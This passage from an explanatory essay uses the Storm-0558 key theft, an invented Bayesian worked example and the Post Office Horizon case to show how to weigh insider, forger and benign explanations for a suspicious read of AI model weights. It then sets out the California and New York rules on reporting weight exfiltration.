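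### The 46 hypotheses about the stolen key

Identifying the group didn't show who had taken Microsoft's signing key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. In one, the intruder had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography. In another, an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it. Microsoft assigned teams to the hypotheses and asked them to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

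Everything investigators learned about Storm-0558 is compatible with an insider having stolen the key, because the group's servers, working hours and methods would have looked the same if an employee had passed it the key. Microsoft's insider-threat investigation found no evidence of a malicious insider, and the company considers one unlikely. The lack of evidence is a weak reason to exclude an insider, since Microsoft no longer had logs that might have recorded the theft. A better reason to favour an outside thief is that Storm-0558 had already entered Microsoft's network in 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems, though this shows only that the group was interested in those systems and not that it had a way to reach the key.

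At Okafor's company too, a forged token does not necessarily mean that an outsider was responsible, because an administrator with access to the signing key could forge one in Okafor's name. If the company finds evidence of forgery, it should investigate who had access to the key as well as who might have broken in.

### Weighing three explanations for one read

A clue helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true:

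likelihood ratio = P(evidence | first explanation) ÷ P(evidence | second explanation)

Storm-0558's working hours are much more likely if the group works in Beijing than if it works in Moscow, so the likelihood ratio for those two cities is high. The ratio for Beijing and Singapore is close to 1 because they share a time zone, so the hours barely help to distinguish them.

The company can apply the same reasoning to the read at 03:12. Suppose it considers three explanations:

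- **Ordinary job:** Okafor's portal was running approved work overnight.
- **Insider:** Okafor was copying the file for herself, using a genuine token.
- **Forger:** someone else was using a forged token in her name.

All the probabilities below are invented. The company starts with a prior for each explanation, which is an estimate of its probability based on the outcomes of similar alerts. It then learns that the read came from a machine Okafor doesn't normally use, and later that the identity provider has no record of issuing the token.

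| | Ordinary job | Insider | Forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.989 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Chance of an unusual machine | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Estimate after learning about the machine | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| Chance of a missing issuance record | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Estimate after learning about both | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.2% |

To update the estimates, the company multiplies each explanation's prior by the chance of the evidence under that explanation. For the unusual machine, this gives 0.000989 for an ordinary job, 0.003 for an insider and 0.0005 for a forger. The total is 0.004489, and the insider's share is 67 per cent. The company then multiplies each result by the chance of a missing issuance record under the same explanation and recalculates the shares.

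Before the company learned that the record was missing, insider copying was six times as likely as forgery. But the record is 950 times as likely to be missing under forgery as under insider copying, so forgery is now about 158 times as likely.

The account name doesn't change the estimates if ordinary jobs, insiders and forgers are each equally likely to involve any account that can read the weights. If 20 employees have such accounts, the chance of seeing "okafor" is 1 in 20 under all three explanations, so every likelihood ratio is 1. The name would change the estimates if it were more likely under one explanation than another. For example, a forger might prefer the account with the widest permissions.

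### When the numbers mislead

Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the two clues are independent under each explanation. For example, if Okafor was running an ordinary job, an unusual machine must not make a missing record more likely. That assumption might be false. If the machine is unusual because someone installed it last week, its logins may go through a server whose logs the company isn't collecting yet.

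If 20 per cent of genuine logins from such machines have no issuance record, instead of 0.1 per cent, the same evidence gives final estimates of 16 per cent for an ordinary job, 47 per cent for an insider and 37 per cent for a forger. The most likely explanation is now the insider, Okafor. The company should therefore check whether other logins from that machine left issuance records before relying on the missing record.

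The result also depends on the prior. If the company had set the prior for forgery at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 and kept the original chances for both clues, the final estimate would be 54 per cent for forgery and 34 per cent for an insider. A prior for forgery is hard to justify because most companies have never found a case, and a company that doesn't look for forged tokens won't find any. The company should try several priors and check whether its conclusion changes.

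The list of explanations may also be incomplete, because an outsider could have stolen a genuine token or taken control of Okafor's laptop. Either intrusion would leave an issuance record, so it can look like insider copying.

### Blaming the innocent and believing the guilty

If the company had stopped investigating after it found the unusual machine, it would have estimated a 67 per cent chance that Okafor was responsible and might have dismissed her, even though that estimate left a one in three chance that she had done nothing wrong. The issuance record was the evidence most likely to clear her, and she had no access to it.

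The possibility of forgery also gives a guilty employee a defence. Suppose Okafor did copy the file but claims that someone forged her token. If the company finds a matching issuance record, the estimated probability of forgery falls from 11 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. The company still can't rule out that an outsider stole her token and used it. The chance of that is about one in nine, if theft was initially as likely as forgery and a stolen token was as likely as a forged one to appear on an unusual machine.

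If the company has deleted its issuance records, it can't test her claim, and the estimate for forgery stays at 11 per cent. Poor records therefore help a guilty employee as well as harming an innocent one.

### The Post Office Horizon case

A British court case offers an analogy, though it involved no forged tokens. Subpostmasters ran local Post Office branches and kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system operated by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. In the High Court ruling *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, Fraser (2019) examined whether the system could be at fault.

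In the version of Horizon that branches used until 2010, Fujitsu's support staff could remotely insert a transaction into a branch's accounts. The software attached the user ID of whoever was logged in at the counter. If nobody was logged in, it left the ID blank. Fujitsu's entry could therefore look as though the subpostmaster or an assistant had made it.

For years the Post Office had publicly denied this was possible. A Fujitsu witness at first told the court that inserted transactions would carry a counter number above 32, which would show they came from outside the branch. Fujitsu corrected this only in early 2019, after a former member of its support staff gave a different account. The former employee also said that when staff couldn't find the cause of a shortfall, they assumed the subpostmaster was to blame. Fraser accepted his evidence.

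The Post Office argued that harmful remote changes must be extremely rare. It said that remote changes were a tiny share of all transactions and that only a small share of those were negligent or dishonest, so the overall risk came from "multiplying a small chance by a small chance". Fraser replied that this confused whether staff could make such changes with how often they did, and that there was little if any evidence for the "tiny percentage".

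The argument also has a statistical weakness. A remote change may be very unlikely in a randomly chosen transaction, but an investigator has to compare it with the other possible causes of a particular shortfall, and theft by a subpostmaster may be rare too. In the invented example, the probability that the forger was responsible rose from 0.1 per cent to 99 per cent for the same reason.

The Post Office could not support its low estimate with logs either. Fujitsu had no logs of its most privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when those users logged on and off. The surviving records showed 2,175 uses of one especially powerful role between 2009 and 2019, but did not reliably show what the users had done.

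The analogy has limits. Fujitsu's staff had real access and often used it to correct errors, whereas a forger chooses a name to deceive. Software faults were also a large part of the case, and Fraser was ruling on the system, not on whether each subpostmaster had taken money. But like Okafor, the subpostmasters needed evidence that other people held. They could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu for anything more. A company that suspects Okafor could avoid repeating this by preserving the access and issuance records at once and letting her, or an expert acting for her, examine them before it decides.

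### What California and New York require companies to report

A company that thinks someone has taken its weights may also have to tell the authorities. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to report "critical safety incidents". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these include "unauthorized access to, modifications of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (exfiltration means copying data out), but only when this "results in death or bodily injury". The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the limit is 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025).

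New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor first signed defined reportable incidents more broadly and did not require that anyone had been hurt. According to the National Law Review, developers would have had to report incidents including "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of model weights" if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers then amended the Act, and its wording on weights now follows California's, including the condition about death or injury.

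The amended Act still sets a shorter deadline. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it did.

If an intruder copies the weights and nobody is hurt, these provisions on weights do not require a report in either state, even if the company knows that a foreign agency has its model. Other laws or the company's contracts might still require disclosure. New York does require developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

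If someone uses a stolen copy to cause a death, the company has to decide whether access was "unauthorized" when the file store's log marks every read as "Granted". The file store authorised the forger's reads in the technical sense, but nobody entitled to give permission did so, which makes the reads unauthorised in the ordinary sense. The ordinary sense suits the purpose of these laws better, since under the technical one the most successful forgeries would never count as unauthorised access, but a court might have to settle the point.

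The company does not need to know who the intruder was to report the incident. According to IRMI, which publishes information on risk and insurance, New York's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. None of these requires a name. In the invented example, the unusual machine alone made it 78 per cent likely that the read was unauthorised. That figure covers both an insider copying the file for herself and a forger, since neither has permission. The company could therefore have good reason to believe the access was unauthorised while still unsure whether to suspect Okafor.

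What it can truthfully report depends on what it has checked.

| What the company has found | A report it could support | A report it could not support |
|---|---|---|
| Every read used an account with permission, but nobody has compared the reads with issuance records | The log shows only permitted accounts, and the company has not checked for forged tokens | Nobody gained unauthorised access |
| A read has no matching issuance record, and the records are otherwise complete | Someone probably read the file with a forged token | An outsider stole the model |
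| All 400 files have unmatched reads, and 2 terabytes went to an unfamiliar address that night | A copy of the model very probably left the network | Okafor, or a particular state, took it |

Microsoft's experience in 2023 suggests how much a company might know by each deadline, though neither law existed then and the intruders took email, not model weights. A 72-hour limit starting with the State Department's report would have ended on 19 June, when State knew of six compromised accounts but Microsoft still believed the tokens were stolen. By 1 July, when a 15-day limit would have ended, Microsoft knew that the intruders were forging tokens but not how they had obtained the key. An early report is therefore more likely to be right about which files someone read than about how they got in, and the company should label any explanation of the intrusion as provisional.
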